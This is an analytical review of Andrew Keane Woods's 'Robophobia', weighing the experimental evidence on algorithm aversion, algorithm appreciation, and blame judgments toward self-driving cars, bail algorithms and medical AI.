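# The psychology of algorithm aversion in Andrew Keane Woods's "Robophobia"

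## What Woods argues and which studies he relies on

The American law professor Andrew Keane Woods uses "robophobia" to mean a bias against robots, algorithms and other nonhuman decision-makers. Psychologists have long compared human judgment with the output of formulas, and more recently they have run experiments on which one people trust. Woods brought this research into legal scholarship, where most writing on algorithms concerns the harm they do to people. He focuses instead on how people harm themselves by misjudging algorithms.

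Woods (2022), in *Robophobia*, argues that people tolerate enormous risks from one another and almost none from machines. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year and few of those deaths make the news, while a single death involving a self-driving car can bring headlines and demands for new policy. He holds that this bias shapes law as well as private choices, and that it causes avoidable deaths and unfairness. *Our Robophobia* (Woods, 2020), a short version for general readers, cites an estimate by the research institute RAND that releasing self-driving cars once they are 10 percent better than human drivers, rather than waiting until they are 75 percent better, would save hundreds of thousands of American lives. His main example of unfairness is bail, where he thinks using algorithms could greatly reduce the number of people jailed, and reduce racial bias, without making the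 public less safe.

Woods uses "robot", "machine" and "algorithm" interchangeably. An algorithm in this sense is any fixed procedure or trained system that produces a forecast, recommendation or decision, such as a table of points or the software in a driverless car. Psychologists use narrower terms. Algorithm aversion means preferring a human forecaster or decider to an algorithm that performs at least as well. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues reported it in 2015, especially among people who had seen the algorithm err. In 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues found that people gave the same advice more weight when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from a person. They called this algorithm appreciation, and it is close to the opposite of algorithm aversion. Automation bias is relying too much on a machine's output because a machine produced it. A common measure of the size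 of such effects is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of the scores. A value of 0.2 usually counts as small.

### When a preference is a bias

Woods argues that a machine should be judged by whether it does the job better than the human it would replace. He likens people who skip this comparison to parents who refuse the measles vaccine because it carries some risk, even though going without it carries a larger one. Similarly, deciding whether to use a bail algorithm requires knowing how often judges are wrong, as well as how often the algorithm is.

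The word "bias" depends on this comparison. Someone who prefers a human doctor to a less accurate program is simply choosing the better doctor. The preference becomes a mistake only if the program does at least as well, on the same task and by a measure of success that the patient cares about. (One might add that the patient needs some way of knowing it.)

These conditions are harder to meet than they look. Woods points out that a perfectly safe car with a top speed of five miles an hour would be useless, and that a bail score can be fair by one definition and unfair by another, because some definitions of fairness exclude each other. Finding the right comparison is also hard. He cites Tesla's own figures, which show one accident or "crash-like event" for every 3.34 million miles with the car's semi-autonomous technology engaged, against a national average of one crash every 492,000 miles,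 a rate nearly seven times as high. But Woods concedes in a footnote that the truest comparison would be with new cars of similar value and performance, and that he lacks those statistics. The Teslas also had people at the wheel, so the figures are weak evidence of how safely a machine would drive alone.

Woods sometimes goes further than his own test. He argues that because machines improve faster than people, it can make sense to adopt a machine that still performs worse than a person. His example is a self-driving car that is only 80 percent as good as a human driver but would soon become much better if widely used. Adopting it may be good policy, but someone who rejects the car today is disagreeing with Woods about a forecast, and it would be odd to call that a bias.

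### Meehl, Grove and the accuracy of formulas

For predictions about people, the evidence on how often algorithms match human judgment is old and unusually solid. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book on two ways of making such predictions from facts about a person. An expert weighs the facts mentally in the clinical method, while a formula or table combines them in the statistical or mechanical method.

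Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the comparison back to a 1928 study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each man, such as his age and the nature of his crime, and counted how many were favorable. He did not even weight them. Three prison psychiatrists did slightly better than this tally at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizable share of cases undecided. By 1954 there were about 20 such studies, and the statistical method did as well or better in all of them. (Meehl had scored one for the clinicians, but its statistics turned out to be inflated.)

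William Grove later gathered 136 studies containing 617 comparisons, on subjects including medical diagnosis, treatment outcomes, success in training, parole violations and business failures. He counted a study for one side only if the gap was large enough to matter in practice, roughly a hit rate of 60 percent against 50. By that standard, 64 studies favored the formula, 64 were about even and 8 favored the clinician. In most of those 8, the clinician had all the information that went into the formula and more. The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), put the average advantage of mechanical prediction at about 10 percent. Woods also cites *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Stefánia Ægisdóttir and colleagues, 2006), which pooled 67 studies of mental health practitioners and found "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical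 methods.

It is safe to assume that a well-made formula predicts health and behavior from a file of facts at least as well as a clinician does, but not that it does much better. The two tied in nearly half of Grove's studies, and in those settings a clinician who trusts her own judgment gives up little or no accuracy. Grove and Meehl would still choose the formula when there is a tie, because it is usually cheaper. These findings don't extend to cars or weapons, for which Woods needs separate evidence.

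The studies also measured accuracy, not attitudes. Grove and Meehl observed that most professionals kept using their own judgment anyway, and Woods attributes this to bias. His evidence for that explanation is uneven. He claims that doctors still favor their intuitions over automated aids, but he cites an experiment by Marianne Promberger and Jonathan Baron whose subjects were patients, not doctors. Elsewhere he does quote a summary of research on doctors, from a paper by Chiara Longoni and colleagues.

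### Five types of robophobia

Woods sorts negative reactions to machines into five types. People apply higher performance standards when they expect near-perfection from a machine but accept ordinary error from a person. They apply higher process standards when they demand an explanation of a machine's decision but let a human judge issue an order without giving reasons. Harsher judgments involve more blame and heavier penalties for a machine than for a person who does the same thing. Distrust includes hesitating to get into a driverless car after riding with a stranger without a thought, and losing confidence faster when a machine makes a mistake. Priority for human decisions is the insistence on keeping a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in the machine's decision, even if the results are no better.

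The evidence he gives varies a great deal from one type to the next.

| Type | Experiments | Surveys and research reviews | News reports, law and argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher performance standards | Studies of patients' preference for human care | An estimate of how safe self-driving cars must be to win acceptance | Coverage of self-driving crashes; rules for autonomous weapons; conflicting demands for fairness |
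| Higher process standards | None | None | Scholars' calls for transparency; European privacy law; judges' unexplained orders |
| Harsher judgments | One 2018 conference poster, with judges as subjects | None | None |
| Distrust | Dietvorst and colleagues on reactions to errors | Surveys of lawyers and car users; a review of 127 studies of trust in automation | A news report on doctors and diagnostic AI |
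| Priority for human decisions | None | None | Engineers' ethical guidelines; scholars' arguments for human judges |

The evidence for distrust is by far the strongest, although Woods mistakenly cites the wrong paper for the central finding. That finding, that people lose faith in an algorithm after seeing it err, comes from a 2015 article by Dietvorst and colleagues, but Woods cites their 2018 article on letting people adjust an algorithm. He cites the 2015 article elsewhere in his notes.

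Woods has much less evidence that people judge machines more harshly. His claim that judges assign more responsibility to an autonomous car and award more damages against it comes entirely from a poster that Jeffrey Rachlinski presented at a conference in 2018. Woods had a copy on file, but his readers had no published study to check until Rachlinski and Wistrich published *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* in 2022. Later in the article, Woods mentions research by Edmond Awad and colleagues in which some people blamed self-driving cars less than human drivers for the same crash. He treats this as bias in favor of machines and does not discuss what it means for his claim about harsher judgments.

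The evidence for higher performance standards also has a gap. Woods writes that patients tolerate mistakes less from robot doctors than from human ones, and his note cites his own earlier discussion of healthcare. The experiments he describes there examine which provider people would choose, pay for or obey, and how they rate doctors who use computer aids. As he describes them, none measures tolerance for mistakes.

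The two types without experiments raise a different problem, because documenting that scholars ask algorithms for explanations does not show that they are wrong to ask. Woods acknowledges this by presenting the five types as a description and saying there may or may not be good reasons for holding machines to higher process standards. But he then uses "bias" to mean any difference in treatment when he sorts the types, and "a judgment error" when he turns to remedies. He can show that a difference in treatment is an error only by applying the comparative test to each rule.

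The law is also less uniform than Woods's fifth type suggests. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, report that more than forty government policies in the United States require human oversight of or involvement in algorithmic decisions. They also identify areas where the law discourages or prohibits a human in the loop.

### From experiments to law

Woods never sets his argument out as a chain of steps, but it needs three:

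1. In experiments, people prefer humans to machines that perform at least as well, and react more severely to machines' errors.
2. The same bias moves voters, judges and officials when they make public decisions.
3. Legal rules that demand more of machines, or that keep humans in charge, reflect this bias.

The psychological research bears mainly on the first step of Woods's argument. To get from private attitudes to public decisions, he largely just asserts that general robophobia matters to a lawyer because "it will inevitably influence laws and policies." The poster on judges is the main item in his collection that tests legal decision-makers directly, so his argument relies on it more than an argument should rely on a poster.

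For the last step, Woods offers examples, including a governor's suspension of self-driving tests, the campaign against autonomous weapons, and a state court's limits on the use of a risk-assessment tool. Such a tool gives a judge a statistical score that estimates whether a defendant will miss court or reoffend, and the judge may depart from it. The examples all fit his account, but they would also fit if the people responsible had sound legal reasons or poor data on the machine, so they cannot by themselves show what caused these actions.

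Some of Woods's own qualifications make it harder to connect the experiments to the laws he discusses. He says that his examples may have different causes, and that reluctance to trust an algorithm's decision only partly overlaps with fear of killer robots. The possible explanations he considers include fear of the unknown, loss of control, worry about jobs, disgust at humanlike machines and overconfidence in human ability. If he is right that the causes vary, an experiment on one of these motives is weak evidence about a law that grew out of another. For example, someone who abandons a forecasting formula after a bad forecast may not have the same motive as a diplomat negotiating a weapons treaty.

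Woods also accepts that people sometimes rely on machines too much. He cites the work on algorithm appreciation and automation bias, and notes that courts across the United States have adopted risk scores despite bad press. "Pro-robot bias is no better than antirobot bias," he writes. Since people can be biased in either direction, psychology alone cannot predict whether a given law will favor machines or humans. One would also need to know which bias was at work in that case.

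Woods also grants that there can be good reasons to reject a machine that is better on average. The machine might shift harm onto a group that already suffers more than its share, or make a powerful company more powerful. He has kept this mixed position. A later profile, Krieger's *Who Decides What AI Decides*, describes him as wanting both faster adoption of AI in medicine, transportation and legal services and more democratic control over technology companies. He calls himself a "techno-realist".

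### Remedies

Woods regards robophobia as an error of judgment, so most of his remedies are standard ways of correcting such errors. The boldest is to switch the default. At present a human does the job until someone makes the case for a machine, and Woods suggests trying the reverse. Licensing offices would issue driver's licenses to robots automatically, while people would have to apply for a non-standard license. Courts would use bail algorithms unless there was a compelling due process argument against them. Opponents could still argue for using a human, but they would have to do so on the merits.

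He also suggests making machines easier for people to accept, for instance by giving them humanlike features or leaving users a little control. Education could help too. For example, a news report on a self-driving crash might give the number of people who died in ordinary crashes over the same period.

Woods's most radical proposal is to remove humans from some decisions altogether. A human supervisor can cancel out a machine's advantages by overruling it when it is right, or by growing inattentive because it is usually right. Woods therefore thinks that in some settings a machine alone is safest, a human alone is next, and the two together are worst. Crootof and colleagues share his worry about carelessly adding a human, but they conclude more mildly that regulators should decide what the human is there to do and then regulate the person and the machine as one system. Woods's best-known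 numbers, the Tesla figures, also fit his ranking poorly. He uses them to show that automation is safer, but they come from cars in which a human and a machine shared the driving, the arrangement he ranks last.

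## Experiments on choosing between a person and an algorithm

Woods starts from the claim that people tend to choose a person over a machine that does at least as well. The results of the experiments behind this claim differ considerably depending on whether participants have seen the machine make mistakes, who the human alternative is, and whether participants can use part of the machine's advice or must take all of it.

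### The 2015 experiments

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people bet money on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. The 361 participants in Study 1, held at a university laboratory, played the part of a business school admissions officer. They received eight facts, such as test scores and work experience, about each of several real past applicants and had to forecast the student's later success as a percentile among classmates. They also learned that the admissions office had a statistical model that used the same facts.

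The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and, after each one, saw how the student had actually done. A second group made no forecasts but saw 15 of the model's, also with the actual results. A third group made forecasts and saw the model's as well. The control group skipped the practice stage.

All participants then made ten paid forecasts, each worth $1 if it fell within 5 percentiles of the truth. Before starting, they had to choose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten. The model was more accurate in the paid stage, missing by 22 percentiles on average, while the participants missed by 27.

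Study 3b used the same four groups but a different task. Its 1,036 online participants estimated how American states ranked, from 1 to 50, by number of departing airline passengers. The task had ten practice rounds and one paid forecast. The model's advantage was much larger here. It missed by about 4 ranks on average, compared with 8 for the participants.

Two tutorials reanalyze the original data and report how many people in each group bet on the model. *An example data analysis* covers Study 1, and *Reproducing the original findings* covers Study 3b.

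| What participants saw before choosing | Study 1: bet on the model | Study 3b: bet on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% | 54% |
| Their own forecasts and the results | 63% | 60% |
| The model's forecasts and the results | 26% | 44% |
| Both | 23% | 42% |

When the groups are combined, 64 percent of people in Study 1 who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with 24 percent of those who had. In Study 3b, the figures were 57 and 43 percent. Seeing their own mistakes did not make people less willing to use their own forecasts in either study.

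The gap in Study 3b is a little over a third of the gap in Study 1, and there is some reason to take the smaller one more seriously. Study 3b was a repeat, with many more people, of a Study 3a that had already found the effect. Dietvorst and colleagues explain in a footnote that they ran it because similar studies before Study 3a had given weaker results, and they wanted to be sure the finding was not due to chance. It held up, but a reader who knows only Study 1 will have an exaggerated idea of its size. (The tasks also differed, so some of the gap between the two studies may come from the model's larger advantage in the second.)

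Study 4 repeated Study 1, except that the human forecaster was a stranger, a past participant whose record the new participant could see. People were again less likely to bet on the model after seeing it perform, so pride in one's own forecasts doesn't fully explain the effect. Pride may still contribute, since participants seemed more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves.

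### Were people wrong to give up on the model?

The model in Study 1 was not very good. If the students were spread evenly across the percentiles, someone who guessed "50" every time would have missed by 25 on average. The model barely beat that, and the participants did slightly worse. Anyone who watched the model for 15 rounds had good reason to be disappointed. The mistake was to choose their own forecasts instead, which were even worse, but people who had seen only the model's results had no direct evidence of that.

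The people who saw both therefore provide the better test. In Study 1, 61 of these 90 participants saw the model beat them over the practice rounds, and even they were clearly less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform. The same difference was significant in Studies 3b and 4 but not in the smaller Study 3a.

In Study 3b, people who had seen both forecasters estimated, on average, that the model missed by 6.5 ranks and that they themselves missed by 8.3. They rated their confidence in the model at 3.4 out of 5 and in themselves at 2.9, yet 58 percent bet on themselves. These averages could hide a large minority who thought they were the better forecaster, but Dietvorst and colleagues also found that, across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in both chose the human. This is the best evidence in the article for a bias in Woods's sense, because poor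 information doesn't explain it. People seem to have used the model only when they thought it was clearly better.

One of Woods's explanations fits these data badly. Drawing on later work by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti, he suggests that people gamble on a human because they think only a human might get the answer exactly right. But wherever the 2015 studies asked about both forecasters, participants thought the model more likely than the human to make a perfect forecast. People who had never seen the model perform expected it to place about 30 of the 50 states perfectly, and those who had seen it still expected about 15. It actually placed 6, so some of the lost confidence was a correction of an overestimate.

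### Woods's summary of the finding

Woods writes that people who trusted an algorithm would "immediately and almost completely lose faith" in it after seeing it err. The 2015 results don't support either part of that claim. Participants chose after 10 or 15 rounds of feedback, so their choices cannot show how they reacted to a first mistake. The loss of faith was also only partial. The share of participants betting on the model fell by about three-fifths in Study 1 and by only a quarter in Study 3b, where confidence in the model fell from about 3.7 to about 3.35 out of 5 and stayed above confidence in the human.

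In a note, Woods also describes the 2015 article as showing that people tend to have less confidence in algorithms than in humans even when they know the algorithm is more accurate. The article's confidence ratings don't support this. People who had not seen the model perform were more confident in it than in the human, and people who had seen it were about equally confident in the two. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people's choices didn't match their confidence, which is a stranger result than the one Woods reports and arguably more useful to him.

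Woods's description is better later in the article, where he correctly says that people are willing to trust algorithms until they see them err. But this fits poorly with the word "robophobia". Most participants who had not seen the algorithm perform chose to rely on it, whereas someone with a general fear of machines would presumably have avoided it from the start.

The 2018 article that Woods mistakenly cites for the "almost completely" sentence has a more encouraging main finding, that people are more willing to use an imperfect model if they can adjust its forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 288 people to forecast high school students' percentiles on a math test. The researchers told participants that the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average, but didn't show them any of its errors before they chose whether to use it. Among those who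 had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, only 32 percent chose the model. The share was 76 percent among those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73 percent among those who could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

People allowed to adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles changed it by less than 5 on average. People with the option to adjust made better forecasts than people without it, because more of them relied on the model. In a later experiment in the same article, people who could adjust the forecasts did not lose confidence in the model after it erred. These results support Woods's suggestion of leaving users a little control. They also suggest that the aversion comes less from distrust of machines than from dislike of being unable to step in, which is at odds with his more radical proposal to remove humans from some decisions altogether.

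### Replications

A later team also found a drop after feedback when it reran the airline task on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the online marketplace that supplied the original sample. Two of its eight groups, with 438 of the 1,840 participants, closely followed the original conditions. In these two groups, 67 percent bet on the algorithm without feedback, and 47 percent did after practice rounds that showed them its forecasts, including its mistakes, and their own. The original figures were 54 and 42 percent. The drop was larger this time, 20 points rather than 12, but people were more willing to use the algorithm in both groups.

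The other groups tested three features of office life. Paying a fixed bonus and asking people to "do your best" made no reliable difference, nor did letting them pick which facts the algorithm would use. Time pressure did make a difference, and with 12 seconds for each forecast, 56 percent of those who had seen the algorithm err still chose it. Their confidence in the algorithm had not changed, but their confidence in themselves had fallen. People's choice between a person and an algorithm depends on what they think of both, so an experimenter who looks only at how often they reject the algorithm can mistake self-confidence for aversion to the algorithm.

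Other experiments have reproduced only part of the pattern. Prahl and Van Swol (2017), in *Understanding algorithm aversion*, compared how much people used forecasting advice from a human and from an automated system. They did not replicate the earlier finding that people generally use human advice more, but after a piece of bad advice, people reduced their use of the automated advice significantly more than their use of the human advice. Because the task and measure were separate from those in the earlier work, the result is good support for the narrow claim that people forgive machines less readily, though the study counts against a general preference for humans.

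Woods cites a study by Maximilian Germann and Christoph Merkle, who found that people choosing between human and algorithmic financial predictions had no strong preference for either. Woods takes this as a sign that aversion may fade in fields with a long history of using models, while Germann and Merkle point to the impersonal nature of financial decisions. Either explanation could be right, but both imply that aversion depends on the kind of task, so one can't assume that a result about forecasting students' grades will carry over to cars or courts.

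### Patients and medical AI

Woods's strongest claim about choice concerns medicine. He writes that patients still wanted human care after learning that a robot would do better, citing Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge's *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Their experiments found that people were less likely to use a service when AI provided it and were willing to pay less for it, among other kinds of resistance. Their preferred explanation is "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will overlook what is special about one's own case.

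Three of the experiments, Studies 3A to 3C, bear directly on Woods's claim. Participants compared two providers on a 7-point scale, where 4 meant no preference and higher scores favored the second provider. The first was always human. The second was another human or a computer, with a record equal to the first's, slightly better or much better. The services were skin cancer screening, emergency triage and implanting a pacemaker.

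Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, re-examined the published averages. People leaned toward the human when the human and the computer had equal records, but they preferred the computer in all six comparisons where it had the better record. Average scores in those six ranged from 4.64 to 5.97, where a score above 4 favors the computer. One of the six was close, and the calculation assumes groups of equal size.

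Longoni and colleagues had written that participants resisted medical AI even when it was explicitly superior, which partly excuses Woods's misreading. Their data show that fewer people chose the provider with the better record, or they preferred it less strongly, when that provider was a computer rather than a second human. This puts the computer at a disadvantage, but it is not a preference for worse care. In a published reply to the criticism, Longoni and colleagues said they had never claimed that people always prefer a human. They described the provider's being human as one consideration among several, which a large enough difference in performance or price can outweigh. A patient who pays extra for an equally good human may be making a mistake, or may simply like talking to people.

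Later surveys of patients fit this milder account. Medical Xpress (2023) reports on a study led from the University of Arizona in which participants were almost evenly split, with about 52 percent saying they would choose a human doctor over AI for diagnosis and treatment. The University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* describes a study in which American adults were more likely to choose medical AI when it performed better and when a clinician was present.

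### Algorithm appreciation

In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore published six experiments that seem to show the opposite of the 2015 studies. Participants first estimated a number, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph or a song's place in the charts. Next, everyone received the same number as advice, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Participants could then revise their estimates.

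The measure was how far they moved toward the advice:

weight given to advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and a weight of 1 means adopting it completely. Someone who first guesses 160 pounds, hears 180 and settles on 170 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Lay people gave advice more weight when they thought an algorithm had produced it. When Logg and her colleagues asked other researchers to predict the outcome, those researchers expected the opposite.

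The effect weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, instead of between the algorithm's and another person's. It disappeared among professionals who make forecasts regularly. They gave little weight to advice from any source, which made their forecasts less accurate.

Woods uses this last result to argue that experts are the people least likely to trust an algorithm. But the explanation he quotes, that experts are "simply less open to taking any advice", undercuts his point. An expert who ignores human advisers as well as algorithms is overconfident, not biased against machines in particular.

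The two sets of experiments conflict less than their names suggest. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail, and the 2015 participants who had not seen the model perform mostly bet on it. Logg's participants could also take as much or as little of the advice as they liked, while the 2015 participants had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none. In the 2018 article's experiments, relaxing that condition more than doubled the number of people who used the model. Both teams found that people were more likely to choose an algorithm over a stranger's judgment than over their own. Overall, the experiments suggest that ordinary people begin by trusting algorithms on numerical tasks, usually trust themselves a little more than they trust strangers, and trust an algorithm much less once they have seen its errors.

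These experiments don't establish how people will treat a machine outside the laboratory. News outlets report driverless car crashes, so passengers may be more like the participants who had seen the model make mistakes. A defendant or a patient often can't see the algorithm's record.

### The average across hundreds of experiments

Two meta-analyses from 2025 pool the results of many experiments, so they show the overall pattern better than any single study can. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants over two decades. On average, people responded slightly less favorably to AI than to the human alternative (Cohen's d = −0.21).

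A difference of that size is easy to miss. If we randomly picked one person's rating of the human and another person's rating of the AI, the human would have the higher rating about 56 times in 100, assuming the ratings follow a bell curve, compared with 50 if there were no aversion. The average effect has also been shrinking, and in the most recent years it is close to zero, particularly for judgments of competence and performance. It is also smaller in experiments that are closer to real life, which suggests that the typical experiment overstates people's aversion outside the laboratory.

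But responses varied around that average. They were more negative in transportation and public safety than in business and management, which helps Woods because self-driving cars and criminal justice are two of his main subjects. They were also most negative toward AI with a body, such as a robot, and less negative toward an AI assistant or a plain algorithm. Woods treats robots and algorithms as interchangeable, but participants evidently did not, so evidence about robots will tend to overstate how much people resist a bail score.

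A pooled average like this measures how much less people like or trust the AI than the human. That gap is a bias in Woods's sense only where the AI was at least as good as the human.

In the second meta-analysis, Xin Qin and colleagues examined when people prefer AI. They found that people do so only when they think the AI is more capable than a human at the task and don't think the task calls for treating them as individuals. If either condition fails, people lean toward the human. Making a machine more accurate addresses only the first condition. A patient who accepts that a program diagnoses better on average may still want a doctor who will notice what is unusual about her, which is the worry Longoni and colleagues identified. A defendant may feel the same way about a judge.

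## Experiments on blame and on the safety demanded of machines

The experiments on choice test whether people would rely on a human or a machine. Courts usually consider a machine only after it has hurt someone, and Woods claims that people then blame and penalize it more than they would a human who did the same thing. If he is right, this bias can enter the law more directly than a reluctance to use algorithms can, because assigning blame is a large part of what courts do.

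### Judges and the driverless taxi

Woods relies on a 2018 conference poster. In the published version, Rachlinski and Wistrich report two experiments with 967 sitting judges from Minnesota, Texas, Ohio, New York, the American federal courts and Canada. The judges filled in a short questionnaire before a talk at training conferences. Probably more than 90 percent of those present took part, so the sample was not limited to judges interested in technology.

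Each judge read about a taxi company whose self-driving and human-driven cabs had similar accident rates. A flash of light from a mirrored building fooled either the driver's eyes or the car's sensors, and the cab hit a pedestrian.

In the first experiment, 531 judges divided the fault between the cab and a pedestrian who had been jaywalking and glancing at her phone. On average, they put 52 percent of the fault on the cab when it drove itself and 43 percent when a person drove it. The difference is modest (Cohen's d of about 0.37), but it could decide a case because in these states a pedestrian who bears more than half the fault recovers nothing. When the cab drove itself, 67 percent of the judges left her able to recover, compared with 51 percent when a person drove it.

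The gap also depended on who the person was. In Minnesota and Texas the human driver had a name, and judges put 39 percent of the fault on Brad, 43 percent on DeShawn and 47 percent on Bonnie, against 52 percent on the self-driving cab. The cab did reliably worse than Brad and DeShawn, but its difference from Bonnie could have been chance. Rachlinski and Wistrich suspect an old prejudice about women drivers. (The averages for the three humans did not differ reliably from one another, although significantly more judges put at least half the fault on Bonnie than on Brad.)

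The second experiment gave a less clear result. Another 436 judges set damages for pain and suffering after a cab hit a man in a crosswalk. The company had already accepted full liability, so the judges decided only the amount. The average award was $330,000 when the cab drove itself and $256,000 when a person drove it. But a few very large awards pulled up both averages, and the median was $100,000 in both groups.

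The groups differed more at the extremes. Six percent of judges awarded nothing when the cab drove itself, against 13 percent when a person drove. Awards of a million dollars or more were more common for the self-driving cab, at 13 percent against 9, but that gap was not statistically significant. The overall effect was significant in a regression designed for such skewed data. It was much larger among Republican judges than among Democrats. Republicans awarded an average of $365,000 when the cab drove itself and $172,000 when a person drove, while the Democrats' averages were close. More than a fifth of the judges gave no figure, and many of them said they had too little information.

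Woods reports the direction of both results correctly but not their size, so his readers can't tell that the typical award was the same. His account also suggests that one group of judges answered both questions, when different judges answered each. The poster can't have included all the published evidence on damages, because 135 of the 436 judges took part between 2019 and 2021, after the conference.

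Unlike court records, hypothetical cases can present two crashes that are identical except for the driver. These experiments are therefore good evidence that judges respond differently to a machine, but much weaker evidence of how much a verdict would change. A one-page story has no expert witnesses or lawyers, and Rachlinski and Wistrich point out that a real defendant would ask for credit for adopting a technology that avoids human error. They also think the effect might fade as driverless cars become familiar.

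When a car has no human driver at all, ordinary people mostly react as the judges did. Among the studies that Rachlinski and Wistrich review, Qiyuan Zhang and colleagues found that people blamed an autonomous system more than a human driver in five of six accidents. Peng Liu and Yong Du found the same in four experiments, and their participants also thought the machine's victim should receive more compensation. But Joo-Wha Hong and colleagues found that people blamed human drivers and autonomous systems equally for a crash that killed a passenger.

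### When a person shares the controls

The pattern changes when a human and a machine share the driving. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), an early version of an article that Woods cites, Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about stories in which a car had a main driver and a standby driver who could take over. Either driver could be a human or a machine, and a pedestrian died in every story.

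In some stories, the main driver was steering safely until the standby driver took over and swerved into the pedestrian. People blamed the standby, the only driver who had made a mistake, far more than the main driver, by about 63 points on a 100-point scale in the first study. Whether the standby was human or machine made no reliable difference.

In the other stories, the main driver failed to swerve and the standby failed to step in. Here people blamed the human more than the machine, by about 17 points in the first study and 13 in the second. They blamed the machine less because a human shared the blame. A fully autonomous car that made the same mistake received 76 points of blame, compared with 60 when it was the main driver with a human on standby and 49 when it was the standby. (These ratings combine blame for the car with blame for the company behind it.) Participants rated the human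 and the machine as equally competent, so low expectations of the machine don't explain the result. A third study, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, found no such difference.

Woods reduces all this to one line, that some people blame self-driving cars less than human drivers "for the same crash". That is true of a single crash in which a human and a machine were both driving and both failed. But most readers will imagine two separate crashes, one caused by a self-driving car and one by a person, and conclude that people are more lenient toward the car. Awad and colleagues did not find this, and the judges were more lenient toward the person.

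In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery tested whom people blame when a car crashes after its AI has told the human to take over. Avery gave 30 Americans eligible for jury service 16 short reports of such accidents and asked them to place the fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the human) to 100 (definitely the AI). The average was about 13. It hardly changed when the AI's developers or the company that built it replaced the AI on the scale, and a further group gave similar answers about cause, blame and legal liability.

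Avery calls this "fumble bias", but the car study alone can't establish a bias. It had no comparison in which one human handed the wheel to another. In some of the reports, the human had also been driving for half an hour or more before the crash, which makes blaming them understandable.

Avery's second study does include a human comparison. Its 130 participants read about a judge who accepted a recommendation, from either an AI or a human expert, to set bail at $40,000 in a case where $5,000 would have been more usual and researchers later suspected racial bias. Participants divided the fault on a scale where 50 meant an equal split and lower numbers put more of it on the judge. The average was 38 with the AI and 47 with the human expert, which was not reliably different from 50. The difference between the two groups was significant but modest (d = 0.41). Avery thinks people blame machines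 less because they don't regard them as moral agents. His participants did rate the AI far below both humans on moral capacity, but those ratings were only weakly linked to how they assigned fault.

People tend to blame a machine more than they would a human when it acts alone, but less than the human when the two fail together. Woods's claim that people judge machines more harshly therefore holds mainly for machines acting alone, while many of the automated cars he discusses had someone at the wheel. His proposal to take humans out of some decisions would also remove the person who now gets much of the blame.

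### Discrimination and medical advice

Woods also discusses Amazon's recruiting algorithm, which the company abandoned after it favored men for engineering jobs. He takes the angry coverage as a sign that the public has little tolerance for machine errors in hiring. But the coverage can't show whether people would have been calmer about a sexist human recruiter. Yochanan Bigman and colleagues tested that comparison in eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring, published in 2023. People felt less moral outrage when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, because they saw less prejudice behind the decision. They were also less likely to find the company legally liable. These findings are the reverse of what Woods would predict. The milder reaction could also be a mistake, since a woman rejected by a biased algorithm loses the job just as she would if a person had rejected her.

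In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested how jurors might judge a doctor who receives advice from an AI tool. A sample of American adults read about a doctor treating a cancer patient. The tool recommended either the standard dose of a drug or one five times as large, and the doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

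Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new American participants and added German adults and German doctors. They included the doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The two studies together analyzed answers from more than 4,000 people.

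| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Nonstandard dose, followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In the original study, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if it had not, a gap of 1.22 points. The gap was the same for the nonstandard dose. Giving the standard dose instead of the nonstandard one raised the score by only 0.68 points, so these potential jurors cared more about whether the doctor had followed the AI's advice than about whether she had followed ordinary practice.

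In the American repeat, the gap shrank to 0.42 points, about a third of its earlier size. The wording of the question and the source of the participants had both changed, so the smaller gap does not necessarily mean that Americans came to value AI advice less. Among German adults, the advice made even less difference. But none of the four groups judged a doctor more harshly for giving a dose that the AI had recommended.

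Neither study included a human adviser, and people might give a doctor as much credit, or more, for following a colleague's advice. But the results are evidence against the fear that jurors will punish doctors simply for following a machine's advice.

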